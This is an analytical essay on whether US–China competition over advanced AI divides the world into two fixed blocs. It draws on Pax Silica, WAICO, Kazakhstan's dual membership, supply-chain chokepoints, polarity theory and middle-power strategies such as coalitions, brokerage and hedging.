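# Is the contest over advanced AI a struggle between two fixed blocs?

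## The fixed bloc model and how to test it

Governments compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and to decide whose chips, models and rules other countries adopt. Commentators often describe this as a contest between an American group of states and a Chinese one. In 2018, Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer were already writing in *Wired* magazine of an "AI cold war", which they warned the United States against waging. Both powers have since set up organisations to gather partners. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with the stated aim of promoting cooperation and global governance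 on AI, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Kazakhstan joined both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. According to Associated Press' *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), the American group promises members technology partnerships and a place in supply chains, while the Chinese group promises them a voice in setting standards. The article takes its title from a remark by Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, who also said, "We don't want this binary choice."

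The fixed bloc model requires each country to be placed on the American or the Chinese side, and Kazakhstan could be placed on either. Both of its national supercomputers run on chips from the US company Nvidia. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this as the most important of the country's dependencies. But Kazakhstan also helped to found WAICO and took in a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025. Someone using the model could treat Kazakhstan as an exception. One exception with 21 million people does little harm to the model, but a dozen that included important countries would ruin it. They could also treat the double membership as temporary and wait for Kazakhstan to choose.

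The US State Department has pushed for a choice. In August 2026, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), it was preparing to tell dozens of countries that signing up to the Chinese group would shut them out of the American one. The department had not publicly adopted that position a week later, as The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) pointed out. By October the Associated Press was quoting a department statement that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while substantively engaging in rival initiatives. Kazakhstan still belonged to both on 22 October, when RUSI called it the only state to do so. (That may be wrong: The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also lists Qatar, a Pax Silica signatory, among WAICO's founders.)

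Whether the contest over advanced AI is a struggle between two fixed blocs depends on what counts as taking a side, which countries matter, and how long an alignment has to last. People who argue about "AI blocs" often leave all three undefined.

### Polarity, blocs and other terms

Polarity is the number of states with far more power than the rest. The Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union far ahead. Europe before 1914 was multipolar. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant.

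A bloc is a group of states that follow one leader across many issues and stay out of the rival group. East Germany, for example, belonged to the Soviet-led military pact and trade organisation, and to neither of their Western counterparts. An alliance is narrower. It is a formal promise of military help, such as the NATO treaty of 1949, and it leaves members largely free to deal with the rival side on other matters. West Germany was a NATO member when it began buying Soviet gas in the 1970s. A coalition is looser still, since its members work together on a particular matter and may disagree on others. Syria, a Soviet client for decades, sent troops to the American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

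Hedging means keeping useful ties with both rival powers to avoid depending on either. Singapore, for example, signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch, and on 21 November 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said at the end of a visit to China that the country wanted to use the best technology whatever its origin. According to The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, Wong gave the example that the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run self-driving trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

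Dual-use goods serve both civilian and military ends. Segal notes that the AI model Claude, which the American company Anthropic sells for office work and programming, also supported US military operations in Iran. Because commercial chips and models can have military uses, governments treat their sale as a security question and impose export controls, which are laws that forbid sales to foreign buyers or require a license for them.

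A bipolar world need not be divided into two blocs, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. Polarity describes how much power the leading states have, while blocs depend on how other states behave. The Cold War stayed bipolar even though Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948, China broke with it in the 1960s and India declined to join either camp. Blocs can also form without bipolarity, as in 1914, when Europe's five or six great powers were divided into two hostile alliances. With AI, the world would be bipolar but have no blocs if only American and Chinese companies could train the best models, and every other government bought American chips, ran Chinese software on them and voted as it pleased at the United Nations.

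### Who holds the links in the AI supply chain

An AI model depends on a long industrial chain. When Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, Madiyev listed what stands behind "every AI solution" in the government's press release (Newsfile, *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership*, 2026): energy, critical minerals, computing capacity, data centres, semiconductors, engineering talent and secure supply chains. A country holds a chokepoint in this chain when companies on its territory provide something that few others can, and its government can stop them from providing it. The government's power to stop them matters because private firms own most of the chain. Segal puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

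The chain starts with minerals. Chips need gallium and other specialised metals, data centres need a lot of copper, and rare earths go into the magnets in drives, motors and much military equipment. Chile mines more copper than any other country. China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths and magnets. Kazakhstan produces copper, titanium, beryllium, tantalum and niobium, and The Times of Central Asia describes the mining company ERG's plan for a plant there that would make 15 tonnes of gallium a year.

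The supply chain is narrowest at the next stage, chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits. American and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment. In 2019 the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from exporting its most advanced machines to China, which limited the chips that Chinese factories could make.

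Several countries help make the chips themselves. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese companies also design and make AI chips, but American export controls keep them from getting some of the best chips and machinery. China's position is much stronger in older types of chip, which made up 88% of global chip sales by volume in 2023. The US Congressional Research Service projects that China could account for 38.2% of world production of these older chips by 2030.

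Energy also brings more countries into the contest. The Gulf states attract AI companies with cheap power, and Kazakhstan hopes to do the same. According to The Times of Central Asia, Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the origin of 28% of the uranium that US civilian reactor operators received that year, second only to Canada. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, so American data centres that use nuclear power run partly on fuel from a WAICO country.

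Data centres use chips and electricity to produce compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's compute by the measure Segal uses, with China a distant second. Other countries are building data centres too. The Kazakh government, for example, plans a site for 100,000 AI processors in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, together with an American developer and Nvidia.

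American and Chinese companies also make nearly all the leading models. The American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to theirs, while many Chinese firms release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Open-weight models make it harder to assign users to a bloc, because users need no continuing permission from the country that made the model. For example, the two main Kazakh-language models are built on parameters that the American company Meta published. RUSI counts this among the things the United States supplies, though Meta could hardly withdraw files that others have already downloaded.

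Users are the last link in the chain, and nobody controls them. India, Indonesia, Brazil and the European Union are large markets, and their choices help determine which companies earn enough to survive and whose technical standards spread.

No country holds every link in the AI supply chain. The US government acknowledged that no nation can secure the technology's foundations alone when it announced that ten Pax Silica participants had signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 (full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). Supporters of the bloc model will point out that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have close security ties to the United States, so nearly everything between the mine and the finished chip sits within one bloc. Sceptics will answer that those countries have their own commercial interests, and that the minerals at the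 start of the chain come largely from the other bloc.

### Five claims

Under the fixed bloc model, two powers each lead a stable group of states, and the contest over AI runs between the two groups. That amounts to five separate claims:

1. Capability sits with two states.
2. Every other state that matters sides with one of them.
3. Sides last.
4. Siding on AI goes with siding on trade, security and research.
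5. One side's gain is the other's loss.

Analysts can test the claim about capability by counting chips, models and researchers, but it is hard to choose what to count. The United States and China are well ahead in leading models and compute. If the measure is links in the supply chain that nobody else can replace, the Netherlands and Taiwan also belong on the list, although neither trains top models. The answer may also change. The middle powers, states other than the United States and China with enough resources or position to affect the outcome, hope to gain an advantage in some part of the chain and so create a multipolar AI world. Segal doubts that they can, and adds that the followers may never catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

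The claim about siding depends mostly on what "that matters" means. A defender of the model who decides which states matter after looking at the cases can dismiss every counterexample as too small. A fairer test sets the criterion first. A state matters if others could not replace its part in the supply chain within a few years, or if its market is large enough to affect which technology spreads. By this criterion, there is a reasonable case that Kazakhstan matters because of its uranium, but only a weak case on other grounds.

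"Sides with" needs the same care, because a government gives up little by signing a non-binding text. On 9 September 2026 Singapore, already in Pax Silica, was considering an invitation to join WAICO, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that the country's overall relationship with each partner mattered more than comparisons between individual initiatives, as The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* reported. Blocking a profitable export or turning down cheap equipment is better evidence than a signature, because the government has given something up for its side.

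Nobody can yet observe whether the AI groupings last, because Pax Silica is not quite a year old and WAICO is under five months old. The evidence has to be indirect, and can come from the record of older alliances and from what a partner would lose by leaving. Dependence may keep a partner in a grouping or push it to look elsewhere. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer started late because the country was waiting for an American export licence. A government in that position might conclude that it must stay on good terms with the United States, or that it needs a second supplier.

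A bloc differs from a coalition in that its members take the same sides on AI as on everything else. One can test this by comparing a state's AI memberships with its trade, its military ties, its votes at the United Nations and the countries its scientists publish with. If the same partners turn up each time, the word "bloc" fits. The result can be mixed, as in Singapore. It is discussing an upgrade of its free trade agreement with China, and its regulators have compared its AI governance frameworks with both Chinese and American ones. Yet Wong conceded that some split may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end technology. There might be blocs for the most advanced chips but not for taxis.

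The last claim is that the contest is zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", while the Chinese embassy in Washington says that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths rather than guard against each other. Both statements are bargaining positions, so they are weak evidence. When an American company sells a chip to a Chinese one, the seller earns money and the buyer gets compute, so both are better off. But if the two governments care only about their lead over each other, the sale leaves one of them worse off, whatever the price. Every dealing between them is then zero-sum by definition, and the claim cannot be tested. It becomes testable only if the two countries also want things for their own sake, such as income or protection from accidents and criminals, because researchers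 can then look for outcomes that leave both better off or both worse off.

Some of the five claims could be true while others are false. For example, two states could hold nearly all the capability but have few followers. A zero-sum rivalry could even make followers harder to keep. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that the competition for partners gives power to "swing countries", states that both powers want on their side and that have committed to neither. Hardly anyone defends the five claims without exceptions, so the useful question is how far each one holds, and for which technologies and countries.

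There are three positions on these five claims. People who see a two-sided contest accept all of them, at least for the most advanced technology and the states closest to each power. Those who stress shifting coalitions usually grant that the United States and China are far ahead, but they deny that other states side with one of them on every issue or stay on the same side over time. Those who stress mutual dependence between the rivals can accept that capability is concentrated in two states, and even that most others lean toward one of them, but they reject the claim that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

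## The case for a two-sided contest between the United States and China

People who see the AI contest as two-sided usually start from the lead that the United States and China have over other countries, and treat membership of groups such as Pax Silica as secondary. Much of their reasoning goes back to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that allies matter much less in a bipolar world than in a multipolar one.

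Waltz began from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. A state that fears a strong rival can balance internally, by building up its own economy, army and weapons, or externally, by gaining allies or drawing away the rival's. Before 1914 no great power in Europe was strong enough to feel safe alone. Germany had only one dependable ally among the others, Austria-Hungary, and could not risk its defeat. When Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia, Germany followed it into war.

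In a bipolar system no third state is strong enough to offset the rival leader, so each leader has to rely mainly on itself. For the same reason, it can lose an ally without serious harm. One of Waltz's examples was the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France, the two most important American allies, invaded Egypt. The United States opposed them and put enough financial pressure on Britain to end the operation. Germany could not have treated Austria-Hungary that way in 1914. Waltz (2000) later wrote that competition between two powers is also simpler, because it is harder to judge who is stronger when there are more powers.

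If this is right, Kazakhstan's double membership does little to weaken the two-sided view. That view depends on whether the United States and China can each build the best AI on their own, and neither needs Kazakhstan to do so.

But Waltz's conclusion depends on allies contributing little that the leader could not provide itself. In 1956 the United States made its own steel, aircraft and bombs. In AI it relies on ASML's machines and Taiwan's chip factories. Losing either would harm American AI far more than the quarrel over Suez harmed American power. A defender of Waltz could reply that the United States would build its own machines and factories, but this internal balancing would take years, and China would be catching up in the meantime. His argument therefore holds for most countries, but not for the few suppliers that the United States cannot quickly replace.

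### How Lind counts great powers

The argument also depends on the world being bipolar. In *Back to Bipolarity*, the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) complains that people debate whether China is catching up with the United States without saying how much power a country needs to count as a great power. She looks to history for that threshold.

Lind starts with the countries that historians and political scientists regard as great powers between 1820 and 1990. For each decade, she calculates their capabilities as a percentage of those of the leading state, which was Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. This gives her 76 economic comparisons and 92 military ones. She takes the middle half of the results as the normal range for a great power, and the bottom of that range as the threshold for being one.

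Lind then checks which measures separate great powers from other countries. GDP per person does not, since many small countries are rich. The Soviet Union was a great power, yet its GDP per person never exceeded 37% of the American level. GDP works better, but it can overstate the power of a poor country with a huge population, which consumes most of what it produces. She therefore also uses a composite measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. China's GDP is 130% of America's after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, and its GDP per person is a little over a quarter of America's, so its composite score is 36% of the American score.

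| Measure, as a share of the leading state's level | Normal range for great powers, 1820–1990 | Median | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | 130% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28% | 15% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 32% |
| Military personnel | 88–267% | 175% | 153% |

China is the only country besides the United States that passes all four thresholds. Japan and Germany have large enough economies, but they spend only 5% and 7% as much as the United States on their armed forces. India passes on GDP and number of soldiers, but its composite score is 6%, and its military spending is at most 10% of the American level. Russia just reaches the normal range on the composite measure and falls short on both military measures. In *The Multipolar Mirage*, Lind (2025) repeated the conclusion that the United States and China are the only great powers.

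Lind's figures also show how far behind a serious rival can be. The typical great power had an economy about a quarter the size of the leader's. The Soviet economy peaked at around 40% of American GDP (Lind gives both 37% and 44%), yet the Soviet Union occupied American diplomats and generals for four decades. It spent 12–14% of its GDP on defence to do so, whereas China spends an estimated 1.7–2%. China could therefore put far more into a contest than it does now. By this reasoning, trailing the United States in AI does not rule China out as a serious rival.

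The threshold is less firm than it looks in the table. Lind sets it at the 25th percentile of historical great powers' scores, so a quarter of those scores fall below it on every measure. China is on her list of great powers from 1950, yet its composite score was only 2% in 1990, though Lind notes that scholars disagree about whether Cold War China belongs on the list. Narrowly missing one threshold is therefore weak evidence that a country is not a great power. But Japan, Germany and India fall well short on military spending, where all three are within the 2–13% range that was normal for middle powers.

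The bigger difficulty is that Lind measures power in general. She cites research that puts the United States and China first in AI, but she does not count chips or models herself. She assumes a strong economy can pay for whatever technology matters at the time, though her own cases of Japan and Germany show that a government may have the means and choose not to use them. The ranking can also change within a couple of decades. China crossed the composite threshold only twelve years after scoring 2%, and Lind thinks the world is most likely to become multipolar through India's rise.

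### What American officials have argued

American officials also describe a two-sided contest, but they care much more than Waltz did about what partners do. *Winning the Race* (2025), the AI action plan that the White House published in July, opens with President Trump's statement that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025), the plan contains more than 90 federal policy actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House compared the contest to the space race and said that "the United States and its allies" must win it.

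In the plan, the administration wanted other countries mainly as customers. It called for the United States to export its "full AI technology stack", everything from chips to applications, and described failing to do so as an "unforced error". In *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026), a collection of forecasts from the Atlantic Council think tank, Tess deBlanc-Knowles connects this export policy with Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Both reflect the view that the United States wins when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology.

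By August 2026 American officials also wanted partners to stay out of the Chinese group. One told Reuters that it was hard to see how a country could be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to an initiative that China designed "to advance a competing vision for AI". The State Department's draft letter to partners contained the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The demand has a practical reason, because the United States wants its partners in Pax Silica to take part in joint projects and export controls, and a shared export control fails if one member lets the goods through. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that politicising trade and technology would stifle progress in AI and serve no one's interests.

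These policies do not fit together well. Eight months after agreeing to sell advanced chips to China, the administration objected to Kazakhstan joining a Chinese-led organisation. The policies also do not fit Waltz's argument. If a leading power in a bipolar world can lose an ally as important as France without much concern, it should not worry about Kazakhstan joining such an organisation.

Supporters of the two-sided view could explain the worry by pointing out that Kazakhstan has minerals the United States wants, so its choice may have material consequences. They could also say that officials may be overreacting. Lind quotes another political scientist, Barry Posen, who called bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction", because each leader watches the other obsessively and treats its every gain as a loss. That is plausible, but if leaders in a bipolar world worry even about partners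 who hardly matter, the officials' worry is weaker evidence of which partners matter.

### The nuclear parallel

Many governments are now funding their own AI, including those of Japan, India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and several European countries. Those who see a two-sided contest reply that smaller powers did much the same with nuclear weapons. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) points out that Britain, France, China, India, South Africa and Israel all developed them during the Cold War, but the United States and the Soviet Union remained dominant.

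Britain and France each had a few hundred nuclear warheads when the superpowers had tens of thousands, but they were not superpowers mainly because they lacked other kinds of power. The French force was meant to deter a Soviet attack, which it could do with a small number of warheads. It could not give France an army able to fight the Soviet one, or the money to arm governments and rebels on other continents. Similarly, a government with its own data centre and language model might be able to keep public services running if a foreign supplier cut it off, but still be far behind the United States and China.

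In some respects the nuclear parallel understates the lead of the two AI powers. France built most of its nuclear force itself, and no foreign government could switch it off. Johannes Späth argues in *The Great AI Game* (2026) that no state except the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI technology, whatever it spends. Other governments can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms. Britain, the third-largest spender on AI from 2013 to 2024, spent less than a quarter as much as China. A small AI capability may also lose its value faster than a small nuclear arsenal. A few warheads that could reach Moscow were enough to deter the Soviet Union however many it had, but a model that protects a bank's network may be useless once attackers have a better one.

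The parallel is weaker when it comes to how the technology spreads, because people can download open-weight models, which makes AI easier to obtain than a warhead. Späth describes a "rubber-band" dynamic, in which open models repeatedly come close to the best models within months. If that continues, a country that trains no leading models could still use AI nearly as good as that of the countries that do. The United States and China would then dominate the development of AI but not its use. This could change if companies stopped publishing their models. Reuters reported in August that the Chinese government was weighing restrictions on foreign access to some of the country's leading models.

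Small nuclear arsenals left the world bipolar but still affected the blocs. France tested its first bomb in 1960, and in 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country. France stayed in the alliance, but having its own bomb made it easier to refuse American leadership. The United States or China might likewise find it harder to direct a country with modest AI of its own. The nuclear parallel therefore supports the claim that two states hold the capability, but it is evidence against the idea that other countries follow them.

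Al Majalla also gives a counterexample from before the First World War, when Britain and Germany raced to build Dreadnought battleships in a Europe with several other great powers. Two countries can race in one technology without making the world bipolar, if power depends largely on other things. Germany's battleships were no use against the Russian army on its eastern border. Späth thinks AI is different because computing power and data increasingly matter more than population or army size. He points to Iran, where the American military used AI to help choose more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That is good evidence that AI makes a strong military faster, but not that a country with excellent AI and a weak military would be a great power.

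### Whether there is a race

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the US Defense Department under President Joe Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are competing in several areas rather than racing toward a shared finish line. They compete over the most capable models, over chips and data centres, and over whose technology and standards other countries adopt. They also compete to put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others.

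In January 2026 Kahl thought the United States and China each led in different areas of AI. American companies had the best models, though by a shrinking margin, and most of the world's compute. China was better placed to spread cheaper models abroad and to use AI in machines and factories. Kahl thought that selling H200 chips to China made such a split more likely, because Chinese companies would have enough computing power to advance in the areas where they were already strong. Each country might then achieve much of what it wanted without either winning.

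Späth disagrees when it comes to the United States and China. For them, he writes, AI is "first-past-the-post", and the best models, the most compute and the best researchers help decide who dominates the world. He thinks other states are in a different contest because they can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building the best.

The disagreement is over whether a lead in models produces leads elsewhere. Kahl says only that this does not happen automatically. If the best models let American companies design better chips and robots, the United States could eventually pull ahead in everything. The rapid self-improvement that Segal mentions would further strengthen the case for a race. But if useful robots depend mostly on cheap motors, good batteries and long experience of running factories, China could keep its lead in robotics with second-best models.

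Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, raises a different objection, that the race is partly a story told by interested parties. Companies that want lighter regulation or public money can say that China will win otherwise, as can officials who want bigger budgets. The story can also become true, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start racing too. In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing.

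A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. In the late 1950s, American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The air force stood to gain from the warning, and by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. The rivalry was real even though the gap was a myth, and the myth helped to justify an American build-up that made the rivalry more dangerous. Similarly, even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is entirely right about the AI race, there could still be a two-sided contest, but one that was more intense than it needed to be.

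American companies lose sales when the United States bans chip exports to China, which suggests that officials believe at least some of what they say about the rivalry. But the decision to allow sales to China of the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, suggests that they don't think the winner of the AI race would dominate the world. A government that believed this would be unlikely to let its only serious competitor buy such a powerful chip.

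The contest can be two-sided without being a race. Kahl himself expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which two powers dominate by being strong in different things. Lind finds that such asymmetry was common among great powers. The Soviet Union built a huge military for its own region but could not have contested an air battle over the Mediterranean or a naval battle in the Atlantic. Elsewhere it relied on propaganda and gave communist leaders economic aid and military help against rebels. The world was bipolar even though the superpowers did not match each other's efforts.

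Some people who reject the word "bipolar" come close to the same view. Ryan Pan, another contributor to the Atlantic Council's forecasts, calls the order behind the AI race multipolar but expects the United States and China to have the most influence. Pan also thinks middle powers are gradually closing the gap. Pan and Lind disagree partly about the future and partly about how large the gap must be for the world to count as bipolar.

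Asymmetric bipolarity makes it harder to argue that the world is dividing into blocs, because if the United States is best at one thing and China at another, other countries have a good reason to buy from both. Al Majalla reports that mixing American and Chinese components is becoming harder as the two governments restrict access to their technology. Kazakhstan and Singapore still manage to do it.

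### Which of the five claims the position needs

The two-sided view depends on the first claim, that capability is concentrated in two states. China does not have to equal the United States for this to hold, but both must be far ahead of whoever is third. The view would fail if India or a group of European countries began to train models as good as the leaders' on chips that neither leader could withhold.

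The two-sided view requires lasting alignment only from the few countries whose contributions the United States or China could not soon replace. On the American side these include the Netherlands and Taiwan, and probably Japan and South Korea. If the Dutch government let ASML sell its best chipmaking machines to China, the United States could do little to make up for it in the short run. The two-sided view can still hold whatever agreements most other governments sign.

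They can drop the fourth claim. West Germany bought Soviet gas without ending bipolarity, and a country that sides with America on chips and China on trade would not end it either. They can keep a weaker form of the fifth claim, that one side's gain is the other's loss, in which the United States and China have to care enough about their relative positions to give up some profit for them. The two countries may still have common interests, and Kahl wants the United States to work with China on shared risks while competing with it.

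It makes sense for American officials to tell Kazakhstan to choose between the United States and China only if countries like Kazakhstan affect the outcome of the contest and will stick to their choice.

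## The case for shifting coalitions of other states

In January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said in Davos that countries caught between rival great powers could compete with each other for favour or "combine to create a third path". He said that a country negotiating alone with a dominant power has to take what it is offered. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, quotes the speech at length. Analysts who apply this argument to AI think that smaller countries can affect the contest, and that neither great power can count on keeping their support. These countries can combine so that as a group they control things the great powers need, or they can refuse to commit so that both great powers have to keep making offers.

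### Combining

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) say the episode showed how much other countries' access to the best AI depends on American decisions.

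Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but argues that together they can keep a meaningful choice between the two. Its proposals include pooling capacity and reciprocal procurement, in which governments buy from each other's companies. An AI company that sells only to the French government may be too small to survive. Selling to ten governments could make it large enough, and those governments would then have another supplier if Washington cut them off. The paper also identifies an opening in physical AI (AI in robots and other machines), where countries such as Japan and Germany already have strong manufacturers.

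Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that India, France and Japan combine Indian engineers, French low-carbon computing and Japanese precision hardware. Its precedent is Airbus, which brought together French, German and British aircraft makers that could not compete alone with American companies. Airbus broke the American hold on the market but took about thirty years to overtake Boeing. An airliner can sell for decades after its first flight, whereas an AI model may be out of date within a year, so a group that took as long to catch up in AI would be selling obsolete models throughout.

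In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Siyi Liu, of the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, wants middle powers to join small coalitions whose members each supply something different, rather than copy what the United States and China have. Liu thinks no country can build every layer of AI at home and that trying can backfire. One example of such shared supply is photonic parts, which use light to carry data in advanced AI systems. The French company Soitec specialises in the base material, Tower Semiconductor of Israel in wafers, and Lumentum of the United States and Sivers of Sweden in lasers. Since each needs the others, none can easily bully the rest. Liu calls this "balanced interdependence" and expects it to deter great powers from coercing the members.

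The photonics example shows that smaller countries have things that others need, but it is weak evidence that they have political leverage. One of the four companies is American, so Washington already has some influence over that supply chain. All four are also private companies doing ordinary business, and nothing in the example suggests that the Swedish government would hold back lasers to defend France. Liu also reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of China's silicon, although China is the largest producer of the raw material, but this gives the two countries leverage only if they are willing to lose the sales.

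Using a chokepoint can also destroy it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Liu presents this as a warning against using trade as a weapon, but it applies equally to a coalition that hopes to frighten a great power. The threat is most effective before the coalition carries it out, because a cutoff gives the great power a reason to develop its own suppliers.

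After the June cut-off, Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* that countries with chokepoints should bargain together. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj lists what each member would bring: chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, fast memory from South Korea, other chip equipment from Japan, energy from Canada and Norway, industrial data from Germany, and talent and security expertise from Britain. The United States could put pressure on any one of them, but together they might be able to trade these resources for secure access to American models.

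Winter-Levy and colleagues give a reason to start on this before anyone knows how AI will develop. They sort possible futures by how fast AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both a motive and the means to ration access to its best models, so other countries need something to trade for it. They find that a chokepoint is useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

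But many of the countries that hold these chokepoints are American allies, and the advice they get often assumes that they will remain so. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, suggests that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should give the United States the help it needs to beat China in return for guaranteed continued access to the best AI. A country that did this would have real influence, but as a member of the American side, so allies' ability to bargain does not show that they are uncommitted.

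### How a broker gains influence

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that technically capable swing states can gain influence by acting as intermediaries between rivals who do not trust each other, a role that allies of either side may be unable to fill. Nobody fully understands how large AI models work, and even a person with complete access to a model's parameters may be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer. Researchers found, for example, that one image classifier mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Companies and governments also keep their models secret, for commercial and military reasons. The United States and China therefore cannot check what each other's models can do, or whether the other is keeping its promises about them.

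Regulators respond by checking procedures. They do much the same with medicines, which they can approve based on clinical trials without knowing exactly how the drug works. For AI, the equivalents are standard tests, outside audits, certificates and rules on reporting accidents. Authority then passes from the engineers who built the model to whoever runs a testing procedure that others trust.

Suppose the American and Chinese governments each promise not to let companies release models that help people make biological weapons, but neither will let the other's inspectors near its best models. Both have long dealt with Singapore, so they agree to let a laboratory there test the models and publish only whether each one passed. If the models pass, each government has evidence that the other is keeping its promise.

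A testing laboratory in Singapore may also have to work with two sets of rules. American rules might require a report on attempts to misuse the model, while Chinese rules require a security assessment filed with the state. The laboratory could run one set of tests and show which result meets which requirement. By choosing the tests, Singapore would help decide what counts as safe in both countries, although it trains no leading model. It would lose this position if it joined either side, because the other would stop trusting it, so a state that acts as a broker has a reason to remain uncommitted.

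Such a certificate would cover only the model that the company handed over, and could not rule out a second model in a military laboratory. Brokerage should therefore work better for products on sale, which anyone can buy and compare with the tested version, than for promises about secret programmes.

Tran's evidence comes from case studies of South Korea, Singapore and India. Singapore published a framework for governing AI in 2019, which industry groups have used as a template. It has also tried to fit together the principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), international technical standards and South-East Asian data rules. India used its chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies in 2023 to move the discussion of AI from security toward development, and Tran finds that later negotiations kept some of this language. Both countries influenced the rules that others discuss.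 But the most important step in the mechanism is for Washington or Beijing to rely on a third state's certificate for its rival's models, and neither does so in any of the three cases. Tran also says that the theory doesn't show that the three governments were following a deliberate strategy.

Most possible brokers also lack the powers they would need. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the AI rules of nineteen countries and the European Union. Eleven of the twenty have a body whose job includes evaluating AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain, Japan and Canada test models when the companies agree. Singapore and India, two of Tran's three brokers, publish testing methods and leave others to apply them, so they do not yet do what the laboratory in the example does.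 They have the skills to start fairly quickly, but the two great powers would still have to want a broker.

### When hedging pays

A state that cannot act as a broker may still gain from dealing with both sides, depending on how likely one of them is to punish it. Suppose a hypothetical country would gain A from access to American AI and C from access to Chinese AI. If it sides with Washington, it gets A. If it hedges, it gets C, but Washington excludes it with probability p, so its expected gain from the American side is only (1 − p)A. Hedging is better when (1 − p)A + C > A, which simplifies to C > pA.

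Suppose A is 10 and C is 3. Hedging then has an expected value of 13 − 10p, where p is the chance of exclusion. This is more than the 10 from siding with Washington as long as p is below 0.3. Hedging is worth 11 if the chance of exclusion is 20%, but only 8 if it is 50%, in which case the country should side with Washington.

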